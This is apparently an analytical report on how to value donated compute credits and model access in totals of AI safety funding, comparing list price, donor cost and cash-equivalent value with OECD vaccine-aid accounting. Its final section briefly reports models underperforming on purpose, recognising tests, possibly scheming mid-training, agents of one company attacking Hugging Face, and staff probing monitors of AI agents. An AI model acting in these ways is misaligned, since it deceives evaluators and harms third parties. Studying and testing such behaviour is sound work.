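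List price is easier to defend for credits than it was for medicines sent abroad, provided that similar laboratories would pay it. The charities applied prices from a market where the medicines could not be used, whereas a laboratory spends its credits with the company that set the list price. The ban on resale does not change what the computing would cost to buy.

The misleading percentages are a closer parallel, because credits can't pay salaries or rent, just as medicines could not pay for fundraising. Suppose a field has $1 billion in cash and $100 million in donated computing, and a researcher costs $300,000 a year. Dividing the combined total by this cost gives about 3,670 researchers, but the cash can pay for only about 3,330, even if none of it goes on anything else. This error remains even if the computing is valued perfectly, so a total that includes credits should also show the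 cash separately.

### The example grant at list price

Suppose the laboratory lets a fifth of its credits expire, and a comparable laboratory paying cash would get a 25% discount. Both rates are invented.

| What the total includes | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All the credits announced | 5 billion tokens at $10 per million | $50,000 |
| Only the credits used | 4 billion tokens at $10 per million | $40,000 |
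| Credits used, at a comparable buyer's price | 4 billion tokens at $7.50 per million | $30,000 |

The $30,000 figure best fits the argument for list price, because another laboratory would have had to pay that much to do the same research. It is also the hardest to check, since the discount and the number of tokens used are usually private. Someone who has only the company's announcement can enter $50,000, but should label it as the maximum value of the credits, not spending on research.

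## Counting a gift at what it costs the donor

When the laboratory uses $40,000 of its credits, the company that gave them does not lose $40,000. If it has spare machines, it pays for a little more electricity. If its machines are busy, it may have to turn away a customer who would have paid for the same computing.

Counting the gift at what the company gave up has some appeal, because research on otherwise idle machines takes very little away from other uses. A company can also make a gift of tokens look bigger by raising its list price, without changing what the tokens cost to supply.

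The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because "cost" can mean three different amounts.

### Marginal, average and opportunity cost

Suppose an AI company owns a server that can process 2 million tokens an hour, which it sells at $10 per million. The server uses $1 of electricity for each hour it works. Spreading its purchase price over its lifetime adds $9 an hour, and its share of the cost of training the model adds another $4. (All these figures are invented.) The company gives a researcher one hour on the server, which could cost it $1, $14 or $20:

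- Marginal cost = tokens used × extra spending per token. The company spends $1 more on electricity.
- Average cost = tokens used × (all the year's costs ÷ all the tokens processed that year). If the server is always busy, this comes to $14.
- Opportunity cost = tokens used × what the company would have earned per token from the use it gave up. If a customer was waiting, this is $20.

Marginal cost is the right measure when servers are idle and the gift is too small to make the company buy more. The company would have paid the same amount for the servers and for training the model if the researcher had never applied.

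Average cost suits a gift so large or permanent that the donor has to get machines for it. The Center for AI Safety's cluster, for example, exists for safety researchers, so its whole cost belongs in the total. For a small gift of spare capacity, average cost can greatly overstate what the donor spends. If the server is busy only half the time, each working hour has to cover two hours of fixed costs, so the average rises from $14 to $27, even though the researcher's hour still costs the company only $1.

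A safety total should leave training out of average cost unless the donor trained the model for research. This is debatable, because the researcher could not use the model if nobody had trained it. But the company trained it to sell to customers and would have done so anyway, so including a share of that expense would count commercial development as safety spending.

Opportunity cost applies when every machine is busy. The company cannot sell the hour it gives the researcher, so it loses $20. The $1 of electricity is not an extra cost, because serving a customer would have used the same electricity. Counting only the electricity would value the gift at a twentieth of what the company lost.

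However, counting lost sales at full price can overstate the cost. A company with too many requests would sensibly drop its least valuable work first, perhaps a batch job sold at half price, and lose $10 instead of $20. It might also take the compute time from its own researchers. If a gift to a university displaces experiments by the company's safety team, a total that covers both does not grow.

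The company may also be able to serve everyone by renting more machines at short notice. The gift then costs whatever the company pays for the extra machines, which can be much more per machine than it pays for the rest.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2026. It bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts from July to September, according to results it added in November to the prospectus for its planned public share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts.

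The $5.0 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If short-term compute cost twice as much per machine as what the other half bought, an extra machine would cost about 50% more than the average one. A company that gives away compute and then has to replace it at short notice pays that higher price.

The cost of donating compute could change quickly. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace its short-term contracts as new data centres open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the original filing and notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. If demand turned out lower than expected, Anthropic would have idle machines that it had to pay for anyway, and lending them to researchers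 would cost it almost nothing.

The prospectus also gives some idea of the usual gap between price and cost. The figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The compute figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total minus the figures for the other two quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
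|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5B | $4.4B | 172% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7B | $3.4B | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6B | $5.6B | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0B | $9.9B | 58% |

In 2025 Anthropic spent far more on computing than it received from customers. A year later it was spending a little over half of its revenue on computing. That share rose from 48% to 58% in the latest quarter, but cheaper tokens explain little of the increase. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without that reduction the share would still have been about 56%.

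As Sacra points out, these ratios do not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, because Anthropic's compute bill also covers other work, such as developing new models. The whole bill was 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so computing for customers cost at most that much. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter, which implies direct costs of 56% of revenue. That margin now looks too low, unless direct costs other than computing made up the difference.

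Not every AI company covers its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar received. At that ratio, donated usage that sells for $30,000 would count as $78,000 in a resource total. Most of the difference is unrelated to the researcher who receives the gift, and a company would seem to give more to safety if it spent more on its next model.

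The tokens alone can cost the donor more than their list price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that the cheapest models on the market sell for less than they cost to run. A gift of those tokens would add more to the total at the donor's cost than at list price, though most people would expect this rule to give the lower figure.

None of these averages can give the cost of one grant. Anthropic's revenue comes from models whose token prices differ by as much as a factor of five, while a safety laboratory might use only one of them. About a fifth of the revenue comes from subscriptions, which do not charge by the token. The cost also depends on the time of day, because a laboratory that runs its tests overnight may use machines that daytime customers have left idle, while one that runs them during working hours competes with those customers. The company could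 work out the cost of a grant from its own records, but the annual accounts do not give an outsider enough detail to do so.

### Surplus vaccine doses counted as foreign aid

Governments faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rich countries ordered more vaccine than they needed and gave some of the surplus to poorer countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps the official total of foreign aid. Its committee of donor governments had to decide how much each donated surplus dose should add to that total.

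The OECD's standing rule is to value aid in kind at the market price at the time of the transfer where possible, and otherwise at the price the donor government paid. The OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022), a staff review of the first year, explains why this rule was hard to apply. Prices differed so much between vaccines and between buyers that there was no obvious market price, and using purchase prices would have made the donors' figures hard to compare.

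OECD staff therefore proposed a single price of $6.72 a dose. They took it from Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poorer countries. It was the weighted average price of the donated doses that Gavi had delivered by October 18, 2021, based on the prices Gavi had negotiated with manufacturers. The OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2021) attached several conditions:

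- Donors had to compare their total with what they had really spent, and adjust it if necessary.
- Expired doses did not count, and other doses normally needed at least ten weeks of shelf life on arrival.
- Donors could count a dose only after the recipient country had taken delivery, so pledges did not count.

In effect, a donor should have entered either $6.72 a dose or its own average price, whichever was lower.

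A few committee members did not want surplus doses to count as aid at all, and Hungary, which had bought some of the more expensive vaccines, insisted on using its purchase prices. A single objection was enough to block the proposal, so the staff issued it as nonbinding guidance. Hungary reported $36 million for doses that would have come to $22.9 million at the reference price.

Donors reported $2.3 billion for nearly 357 million surplus doses in 2021, according to *OECD warns donors against 'complacency' as 'the worst is yet to come'* (Chadwick, 2022). That is about $6.44 a dose. At $6.72 a dose, the total would have been $2.4 billion, so the adjustments reduced it by roughly $100 million.

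The $2.3 billion in surplus doses was only 1.3% of all aid, but it accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of the 4.4% real increase in aid in 2021. Without any vaccine donations, including doses that governments had bought specifically for poorer countries, aid would have risen by 0.6%.

The average also hides wide differences between donors. In *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021*, an analysis for the research group Development Initiatives, Ritchie calculated how much aid each government had counted per dose.

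| Donor | Aid counted per surplus dose |
|---|---|
| Australia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United States | $0 |
| Czechia | $3.97 |
| Austria | $4.56 |
| Belgium | $5.64 |
| Sweden | $5.89 |
| Spain | $6.25 |
| Slovakia | $6.26 |
| Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia | $6.72 |
| Hungary | $10.59 |

Some of this variation reflects different vaccines. But Czechia, Belgium and Hungary each counted about $2.10 for a dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, while Japan, which donated only that vaccine, counted $6.72. As Ritchie notes, Japan either ignored the instruction to adjust its figure or paid more than three times as much as the European governments. The safeguard failed if Japan ignored the instruction, but even if Japan did pay that much and the rule worked as intended, its doses added three times as much to the total as identical doses from the other donors.

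The OECD said that no donor had claimed more than it spent. Its staff had checked the figures with each government, but they would not release all the details because some governments had signed confidentiality agreements with manufacturers. Outsiders therefore could not verify the claim. Five governments, including Britain's, did not even publish the type or number of doses they had given.

### The arguments over the doses

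The critics mainly objected to counting the doses at all. In Eurodad's *CSOs call for entire plan to count donated excess Covid-19 vaccines*, 35 campaign groups argued that rich governments had not bought the doses to help poorer countries, and that by ordering more than they needed while supplies were short, they had left less for everyone else. The groups thought it wrong to reward these governments for donating the surplus, and worried that counting the doses would use up money meant for other aid. They also noted that buyers had paid about $4 on average for an AstraZeneca dose, so counting each dose at $6.72 could let a donor claim more than it had spent.

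The safeguards seem to have dealt with much of that last worry. Ritchie found that Britain had planned to count $6.72 a dose, though it had paid about $2 less, but ended up counting around $4.50. Haje Schütte, an OECD official, argued publicly that the reference price would often understate what donors had spent, because many had donated a mix that included more expensive vaccines.

OECD staff had other reasons for counting the doses. They thought governments might sell their surplus if giving it away earned them no recognition. A fixed price of $6.72 a dose also treated gifts and cash alike, since Gavi would pay that much for a dose if a government gave it money instead. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said it made no sense to exclude vaccines from the aid figures when they were an important contribution during a pandemic.

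Ritchie's strongest argument is about opportunity cost. Governments could not have used the surplus doses themselves, and self-interest alone should have persuaded them to give the doses away. If so, the price they had paid was irrelevant, because they had already spent the money. Giving away a dose that would otherwise have expired cost them only the shipping.

However, the OECD's worry about governments selling their doses suggests that donating them could have a cost. A donor that could have found a buyer gave up the resale price, which might have been more or less than it paid. The staff's proposal instead capped a market average at the donor's past spending. This stopped governments from reporting more than they had spent, but it did not measure what they gave up by donating.

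The past purchase price of computing is misleading in the same way. An AI company that has reserved machines on a contract it cannot cancel is in much the same position as a government with surplus vaccine. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, the rent it has already promised to pay is not a cost of the gift. Unlike vaccine, unused computing time cannot be stored for a busier period.

The OECD eventually tightened the rules. For 2022 it still counted surplus doses, at a slightly lower price of $6.66. From 2023, surplus doses count only if a poorer country or an international health body has asked for them, and donors have to explain why they gave vaccine instead of the money to buy it. The OECD now states that any adjustment should be downward, and has raised the minimum shelf life to six months.

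Most research credits would pass the first of these tests, because researchers have to apply for them. An AI company would find it harder to explain why it had not given money instead, unless the credits cost it less than the cash would have. That would be a good explanation, but it would also be a reason to enter the credits at less than their list price.

AI companies would probably resist publishing their costs, for much the same reason that vaccine contracts were secret. Anyone who knew the cost of a gift and the number of tokens in it could calculate what the company spends to serve each token, which its competitors would want to know. The OECD could ask governments for confidential figures and check them, though this took many rounds of correspondence and some governments had to collect them from several ministries. Nobody has a comparable role in AI safety, so anyone using a donor-cost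 figure would have to trust the company that supplied it.

### The example grant at the donor's cost

The credits that the laboratory let expire add nothing under this rule either, just as expired vaccines added nothing to foreign aid. The company processed no requests for them and lost no sales, unless it had kept machines free in case the laboratory needed them. Only the $40,000 of usage is left to value.

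Suppose that the marginal cost of serving the tokens is 40% of list price (also an invented figure), and that a customer would have paid the discounted price of $7.50 per million tokens for the same capacity.

| The company's situation | Calculation | Cost of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Its machines are idle throughout | 40% of $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Its machines are full for half of the usage | Half of $16,000 plus half of $30,000 | $23,000 |
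| Its machines are full throughout | 4 billion tokens at $7.50 per million | $30,000 |

When capacity is full, the gift costs the company $30,000 in total. The company loses the $14,000 of profit it would have made on the sale, and it spends $16,000 serving the tokens without a customer to pay for it.

The 40% figure is probably too high for a company whose machines are idle. It equals about 53% of the discounted price, which is close to the share of revenue that Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2026, including machines it would have paid for anyway. If electricity and other extra expenses came to only 10% of list price, the gift would cost the donor $4,000. The 40% figure is more plausible for a company that pays its supplier for each hour of use.

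The list-price rule also gave $30,000, the amount a comparable laboratory would have paid. The two rules agree here because the customer the company turned away would have got the same discount as the laboratory. If that customer had been paying full price, the company would have given up $40,000.

These figures are better than list price for measuring how much AI companies sacrifice for outside safety research. They are less useful for judging how crowded the field is, because the laboratory's entry in the total nearly doubles when the company's machines are full, even though the laboratory runs the same experiments. An outsider usually cannot tell which row of the table applies, and so can at best give a range of $16,000 to $30,000 and note that the lower figure depends on a guess about the company's marginal cost.

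## Counting a gift at what it is worth to the researcher

The cash-equivalent value of a gift is the smallest amount of money the recipient would accept in its place. Unlike list price or the donor's cost, it depends on how much the recipient wants the gift. A researcher with a tight budget might prefer $20,000 in cash to $50,000 of credits, because the cash could pay an assistant for several months.

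This rule suits a total that adds credits to cash. If a laboratory would be equally happy with its credits or $20,000, entering the credits at $20,000 gives the same total whichever it receives. The rule also needs no separate correction for credits that expire, because a laboratory would not ask for money to replace tokens it was never going to use.

### What the laboratory would have bought anyway

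Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $2,000 on tokens for an experiment, and a company then gives it those tokens. The laboratory can now spend its $2,000 on something else, so the gift is worth $2,000 to it. The experiment may be worth far more than that to the laboratory, but it would still accept $2,000 in place of the tokens, because it could buy the same tokens with the money.

If the company gives $5,000 of tokens instead, the laboratory has $3,000 more than it planned to buy. It may use them to repeat its tests or try more prompts. But it had decided that this extra work was not worth $3,000, and perhaps it would have paid $1,000 at most. The whole gift is then worth $3,000:

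Cash-equivalent value = price of the tokens it would have bought anyway + the most it would have paid for the other tokens it uses

This formula is a shortcut, and it can undervalue gifts to researchers with very little money. In *Discount/waiver for Academic Research?*, Perlin asked Google for free use of its Gemini models because a project needed over 15,000 queries and had no research budget. Perlin would have bought few queries or none without help, but might have spent a cash grant entirely on queries, in which case credits would be worth their full price. The strict test is therefore what the researcher would buy if given the gift's full price in cash.

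The reasoning also assumes that recipients cannot resell the gift. Currie and Gahvari (2008) point out in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, a review of research on government benefits, that a benefit people could resell would be practically the same as cash. They also distinguish benefits that people can add to from those they cannot. A family in free public housing cannot pay for an extra room, but American households can add their own money to food stamps, which they can spend only on food. Credits are more like food stamps, because a laboratory that runs out can buy more tokens.

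### What people would accept instead of gifts and benefits

Economists have tried to measure the value lost when people receive goods instead of money. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), Waldfogel surveyed Yale students about their holiday gifts, asking them to ignore sentimental value. In January, 86 students estimated that their gifts had cost an average of $438 per student, but said they would have paid only $313 for them. In March, 58 students put the cost at $509 and said that $462 in cash would be just as good.

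In March, Waldfogel asked for almost exactly the cash-equivalent value, and the answers came to 91% of the price, compared with 72% in January. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so he treats the March figure as an upper limit and the January figure as a lower one. Both figures include gifts of cash. Without them, the average gift in the March survey was worth 84% of its price.

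The loss also depended on who chose the gift. Presents from friends were worth 99% of their price on average, but those from grandparents only 63% and those from aunts and uncles 64%. The samples were small, with just 15 non-cash gifts from grandparents, but the pattern makes sense if friends know better what a student wants. Critics object that sentimental value can make up for the loss, and Knowledge at Wharton's *The Psychology of Holiday Gift Giving* describes a study that found no overall loss once recipients counted it. However, API credits are unlikely to have sentimental value for most researchers.

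In theory, food stamps lose less value, because most households would have bought at least that much food anyway. Moffitt (1989), in *Estimating the Value of an In-Kind Transfer*, found no detectable change in food spending when Puerto Rico replaced stamps with cash in 1982, although this was partly because many people had been selling their stamps. Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*, used experiments in two states to estimate that 20 to 30% of recipients would spend less on food than their benefit if they got cash instead. Those recipients valued their stamps at 80% of face value on average. If everyone else valued them at face value, the overall loss was 4 to 6%.

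A benefit can also lose value because it is a nuisance to obtain. Until 1979, households had to pay about 35 cents for each dollar of food stamps. When the stamps became free, enrolment rose by about 25%. If people had valued stamps like cash and could enrol without trouble, removing the charge would not have raised enrolment. From this rise, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin (2026), in *When Food Stamps Became Free*, estimate that a dollar of free stamps was worth about 59 cents to recipients (range 42 to 77 cents). They think much of the loss came from the hassle and stigma of enrolling, since most recipients would have bought the food anyway.

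### Gifts that save other people money

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide which uninsured adults could apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This let researchers compare otherwise similar people with and without coverage. Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer (2019) used the results in *The Value of Medicaid* to estimate how much other spending recipients would give up to keep their coverage.

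Medicaid spent about $3,600 a year on each recipient. Uninsured people had been paying only about a fifth of the cost of their care, and hospitals and others covered the rest. About $2,150 of the $3,600 therefore replaced money that others would have spent, leaving a net cost of about $1,450. Recipients valued the insurance at $0.50 to $1.20 per dollar of net cost, depending on the method, or roughly $0.20 to $0.48 per dollar that Medicaid spent.

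People used more care when it was free and may have valued some of the extra care at less than it cost, which pulled the estimates down. Insurance also protected them from large bills, which pulled the estimates up, because this protection could make insurance worth more than the care itself.

Similarly, if a foundation would otherwise have paid for the laboratory's tokens, a company's gift of credits saves the foundation money and may leave the laboratory no better off. The laboratory would then give up the credits for almost nothing. But entering zero would be a mistake if the foundation spends the savings on another safety project, because a resource total should include money that the gift frees for other safety funders as well as for the recipient. Savings that go to a university's general computing budget may not fund safety work at all.

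### What applies to research grants

The percentages from these studies are a poor guide to the value of credits. A laboratory uses tokens for research, and nothing suggests that its losses would match those of Yale students or poor families. Researchers also apply for credits with a particular project in mind, so a bad match should be less likely than with a personal gift. They may still have preferred cash that the company did not offer.

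A researcher who spends a week on an application and later has to attend interviews and write reports should subtract the value of that time from the value of the gift. For a $1,000 award, this could easily cancel most of the benefit.

The cash a laboratory would accept in place of a gift can also differ from what the research is worth to anyone else. Currie and Gahvari think that one of the main reasons governments provide goods instead of cash is that taxpayers care about what recipients consume. A donor to AI safety might similarly want a laboratory to run more tests than it would choose to pay for. Cash-equivalent value measures the laboratory's preference, not the shadow price of computing, which is the extra research that one more token makes possible.

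Under this method, two laboratories that run identical experiments with donated tokens can add different amounts to the total. One may have planned to buy all the tokens anyway, while the other needed its money for salaries and would have bought none. This conflicts with the argument for list price, which is that identical computing should count the same. Counting the gifts differently is reasonable if the total measures how free laboratories are to pursue their best ideas, but not if it measures how much research they did.

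### When credits are worth more than their price

University overheads can make a dollar of credits worth more than a dollar of grant money. If a university adds 50% to the cost of computing bought with a grant, $10,000 of tokens uses up $15,000 of the grant, so a gift of the same tokens saves $15,000. The US National Science Foundation gave this as an advantage of its cloud credits, which carried no overhead, in *Cloud Computing for CISE Grantees*, a now-archived letter to computer scientists.

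How much overhead a researcher avoids by using donated credits depends on the university and on what the researcher would otherwise buy. In 2015 Grochow, a consultant to the university network Internet2, explained that cloud services bought with federal grants carried overhead while research computers did not. But UC San Diego has exempted cloud computing on outside research grants from overhead since July 2017 (*Cloud Services*). The University of Illinois does not charge overhead on it either. Where a university does charge overhead, part of what the project saves by using credits is money the university would have received.

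Some researchers have grant money they are not allowed to spend on computing, and others have to wait for their institution to approve a supplier. A two-week delay would cost about $11,500 if it left a researcher who costs $300,000 a year with nothing else to do. Most people would find other work, so the real loss is smaller. Credits can also take time to arrive, as OpenAI's review schedule shows.

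Rate limits can matter more than money. *Rate Limit Increase for Academic Use*, a post by Singh on Google's developer forum, describes a project on historical records that needed about 6.3 billion tokens. The account could queue only 3 million tokens at once. At that limit, the first 3.5 billion tokens would take at least 1,167 batches, compared with four at the billion-token limit Singh requested. A doctoral researcher at Harvard replied that the limit made this kind of work practically impossible.

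Neither of them was working on AI safety, but safety researchers who run large sets of prompts could have the same problem. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers academics higher rate limits and credits. The higher limits might be worth more than the credits to someone in Singh's position, but they would add nothing for a laboratory whose experiments already fit within the usual limits.

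Technical help can raise the value of a gift in the same way. *CloudBank* describes a service of the same name that manages cloud accounts for American researchers and provides a help desk, consulting, training and cost monitoring. A laboratory without an engineer might otherwise have to hire one. Valuing the gift at the price of the computing alone would leave out this help.

Researchers may also not know how useful a tool is until they try it. Waldfogel notes that a gift can be worth more than its price if the giver knows something the recipient does not. BioData Catalyst, a platform for biomedical data, offers new users $500 of credits (*How much does it cost to use BDC?*). Some use them to test their methods on small samples and estimate the cost of a full analysis. A trial that reveals a flaw in the plan could save much more than $500.

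A gift of a fixed number of tokens also protects the laboratory if prices rise, while credits stated in dollars do not. *In-kind transfers as insurance* makes this argument about food aid in India, where poor households most need help when food is expensive.

### How to find out what researchers would accept

Nobody can look up what donated credits are worth in cash to a laboratory, and asking the laboratory may not produce an honest answer. A grantee who hopes for another award has good reason to exaggerate the credits' value when reporting to the company that donated them.

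The most direct way to find out what credits are worth to a laboratory is to offer it a real choice between credits and cash. After awarding $50,000 of credits, a funder could list cash amounts from $5,000 to $50,000 and ask the laboratory whether it would prefer the credits or the cash at each one. The funder would then pick one amount at random and give the laboratory whatever it had chosen for that amount. Exaggerating would not help the laboratory, because its answers cannot change which amount is picked, and an exaggerated answer could leave it with the option it likes less.

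Researchers have used similar lists to study food aid. In an experiment from 2022 and 2023 listed in the AEA RCT Registry, respondents estimated how large a gift card welfare recipients would accept in exchange for a box of food, using eight amounts from $0 to $100. The method would be harder to use with AI companies because the donor has to be willing to hand over cash. A foundation could try it with a small group of laboratories and use the results to adjust the face value of other grants.

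Surveys are a less expensive way to estimate what a gift is worth to researchers. *Cyberinfrastructure value* (2022) asked lead researchers about the value of the free supercomputer time and support they had received through an American programme. But Waldfogel's results show how much the wording of a question can affect the answers, and respondents to a hypothetical question don't have to pay what they say the gift is worth.

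Companies already know how many of their credits researchers redeem. This sets an upper limit on the value, because unused tokens are worth nothing, but it doesn't show how much the laboratory needed the tokens it used. A laboratory might rush through its remaining credits in the last week on unimportant experiments. Its redemption rate would be 100%, even though it would have accepted much less than the credits' face value in cash instead.

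Researchers' purchases after their credits run out are more informative. If a laboratory used 300 million tokens a month for free and then paid for 75 million a month, perhaps a quarter of its usage was worth the full price. However, it may have bought less because the project had ended or it expected more credits soon. It may also have bought more than it would have without the gift, because it had learned how useful the model was.

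A lottery would avoid most of these problems. If a programme had more good applicants than it had credits for, it could choose among them at random, as Oregon did for Medicaid, and then ask the losers what they spent on tokens. Their spending would show what the winners would probably have bought anyway. The programme would still need the list of cash amounts to find out how much the winners valued the rest of their credits.

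Comparing a laboratory's own usage before and after a gift is less reliable, because people do not always treat a restricted gift like cash. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2017) studied nearly half a million regular customers of an American grocery chain and found that households spent an extra 50 to 60 cents on food for each dollar of food benefits, but at most 10 cents for each extra dollar of cash. The gap appeared even among households that already spent more on food than they received in benefits, for whom benefits and cash should have been equivalent. *The Effect of Food Stamp Cashout on Food Expenditures* (Fraker, Martini and Ohls, 1995) found a smaller gap in three trials, where replacing food stamps with cash reduced food spending by 18 to 28 cents per dollar. A laboratory may likewise run extra experiments because its credits are meant for experiments, even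 though it could have used them to free up cash.

### The example grant at its worth to the laboratory

The laboratory used 4 billion tokens, which would have cost $30,000 at its discounted price. Suppose it would have bought a quarter of them anyway, for $7,500. The other 3 billion would have cost $22,500, and the laboratory values them at half that price, or $11,250. The grant is therefore worth $18,750 to the laboratory.

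These figures are invented, but half the price is a reasonable starting point for valuing the second, third and fourth billion tokens. The laboratory stops buying after the first billion, so the next token must be worth just under the price of $7.50 per million. It leaves a fifth billion unused, so by the end of the fourth billion another token is worth almost nothing. If the value falls steadily between those points, the tokens are worth half the price on average.

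| Tokens used | Price | Worth to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First billion | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Second billion | $7,500 | $6,250 |
| Third billion | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| Fourth billion | $7,500 | $1,250 |
| Total | $30,000 | $18,750 |

If the credits expired because the laboratory ran out of time rather than useful experiments, the last tokens it used were probably worth more. Valuing the 3 billion extra tokens at three-quarters of their price would raise the total to $24,375, and valuing them at a quarter would lower it to $13,125. Overheads could matter as much. If the university charged 50% overhead on spending from a cash grant, the laboratory would need a grant of $28,125 to have $18,750 left for research.

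Without overheads, credits are a sensible gift when the company's machines are idle, because the company spends $16,000 to give the laboratory something worth $18,750. When the machines are full, the same gift costs the company $30,000. It could instead sell the computing and give the laboratory $20,000 in cash, which would leave both better off.

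## Model access that cannot be bought, and the case for counting it separately

The example grant pays for something anyone with a credit card can buy. Other safety research depends on things AI companies do not normally sell, such as a model's unedited reasoning, a view of its internal workings, or the chance to test it before release. Companies give a few outsiders such access, usually for free and on terms they negotiate case by case.

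### What each depth of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends requests to a model and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of how the model produced its answer and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings, though many people also use "white-box" to describe grey-box access.

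Every API customer can read a model's answers, which is enough to measure how often it complies with harmful requests. But if the model fails at a dangerous task, a researcher with only this access can't tell whether it lacked the ability, was trained to refuse, or was blocked by a separate safety filter.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies may hide this text from customers. Reading it can help testers spot a model doing badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside organisations were given access to it for this purpose when they tested GPT-5. A helpful-only version of a model answers even harmful requests, so it shows what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. OpenAI gave biology experts such a version and asked them to score how much it could help an expert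 or a beginner.

Charnock and colleagues class both of these as black-box access, because the researcher still sees only text. Yet companies have good reason to guard a helpful-only version closely, since a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. The depth of access is therefore a poor guide to how hard that access is to get.

Grey-box access includes token probabilities. At each step a model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Someone who sees only the answers has to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, and a researcher wants to estimate that rate to within about 10%:

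- Relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of tries × probability)
- With a million tries, this is 1 ÷ √(1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 0.1, or 10%

Measuring how often a model gives a particular answer by sampling it a million times costs $10,000 if each try uses 1,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can get the rate from a single request that costs one cent. The saving is smaller for long answers, which a model can word in many ways, and for models that reason first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning. But in simple cases, this kind of access can replace a large amount of credits.

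Fine-tuning lets researchers test whether further training brings back abilities that safety training had hidden. Charnock and colleagues specify that fine-tuning access should be unfiltered, since a service that rejected harmful training examples would be of little use for this test.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a request. Researchers can use them to detect that a model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning does not mention it, as Anthropic's staff found with Claude Mythos Preview. Ordinary answers cannot replace activations, however many a researcher collects. Charnock and colleagues classify a partial view of activations as grey-box access, and the ability to see and change all of them as white-box access.

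With a copy of the weights, a researcher can do nearly all of this on their own machines, and the company cannot easily revoke that access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but companies almost never share those of their strongest closed models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report by thirty authors, some of them from Google, who knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

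### Unreleased models, usage data and work inside a company

Early access to a model can be as valuable as deep access. Test results can affect the decision to release a model only if evaluators test it before release. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to run existing tests but probably not to design new ones. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders should also examine intermediate versions of a model and its training data, because the model might start to scheme midway through training and hide it by the end.

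Usage data are records of what people do with a model. Researchers can collect some conversations from volunteers, but only the company knows how its customers as a whole behave.

A researcher who works inside a company can also see how its systems run in practice. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In August 2026 METR published an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. Their access was still limited by the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, which excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

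### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates powerful AI models, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to let qualified outside evaluators test a model for serious risks before release. Signatories can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. Evaluators should get "adequate access", which can include activations, raw reasoning and a helpful-only version where appropriate. They should also get enough compute and engineering support, and at least 20 business days for most tests.

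After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than a safe one are exempt here too. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

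In July 2025, the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU AI Act, including by requesting access to models.

The Code does not define adequate access precisely, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match each to a standard the Code mentions.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | Standard in the Code |
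|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, raw reasoning, helpful-only and intermediate versions, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
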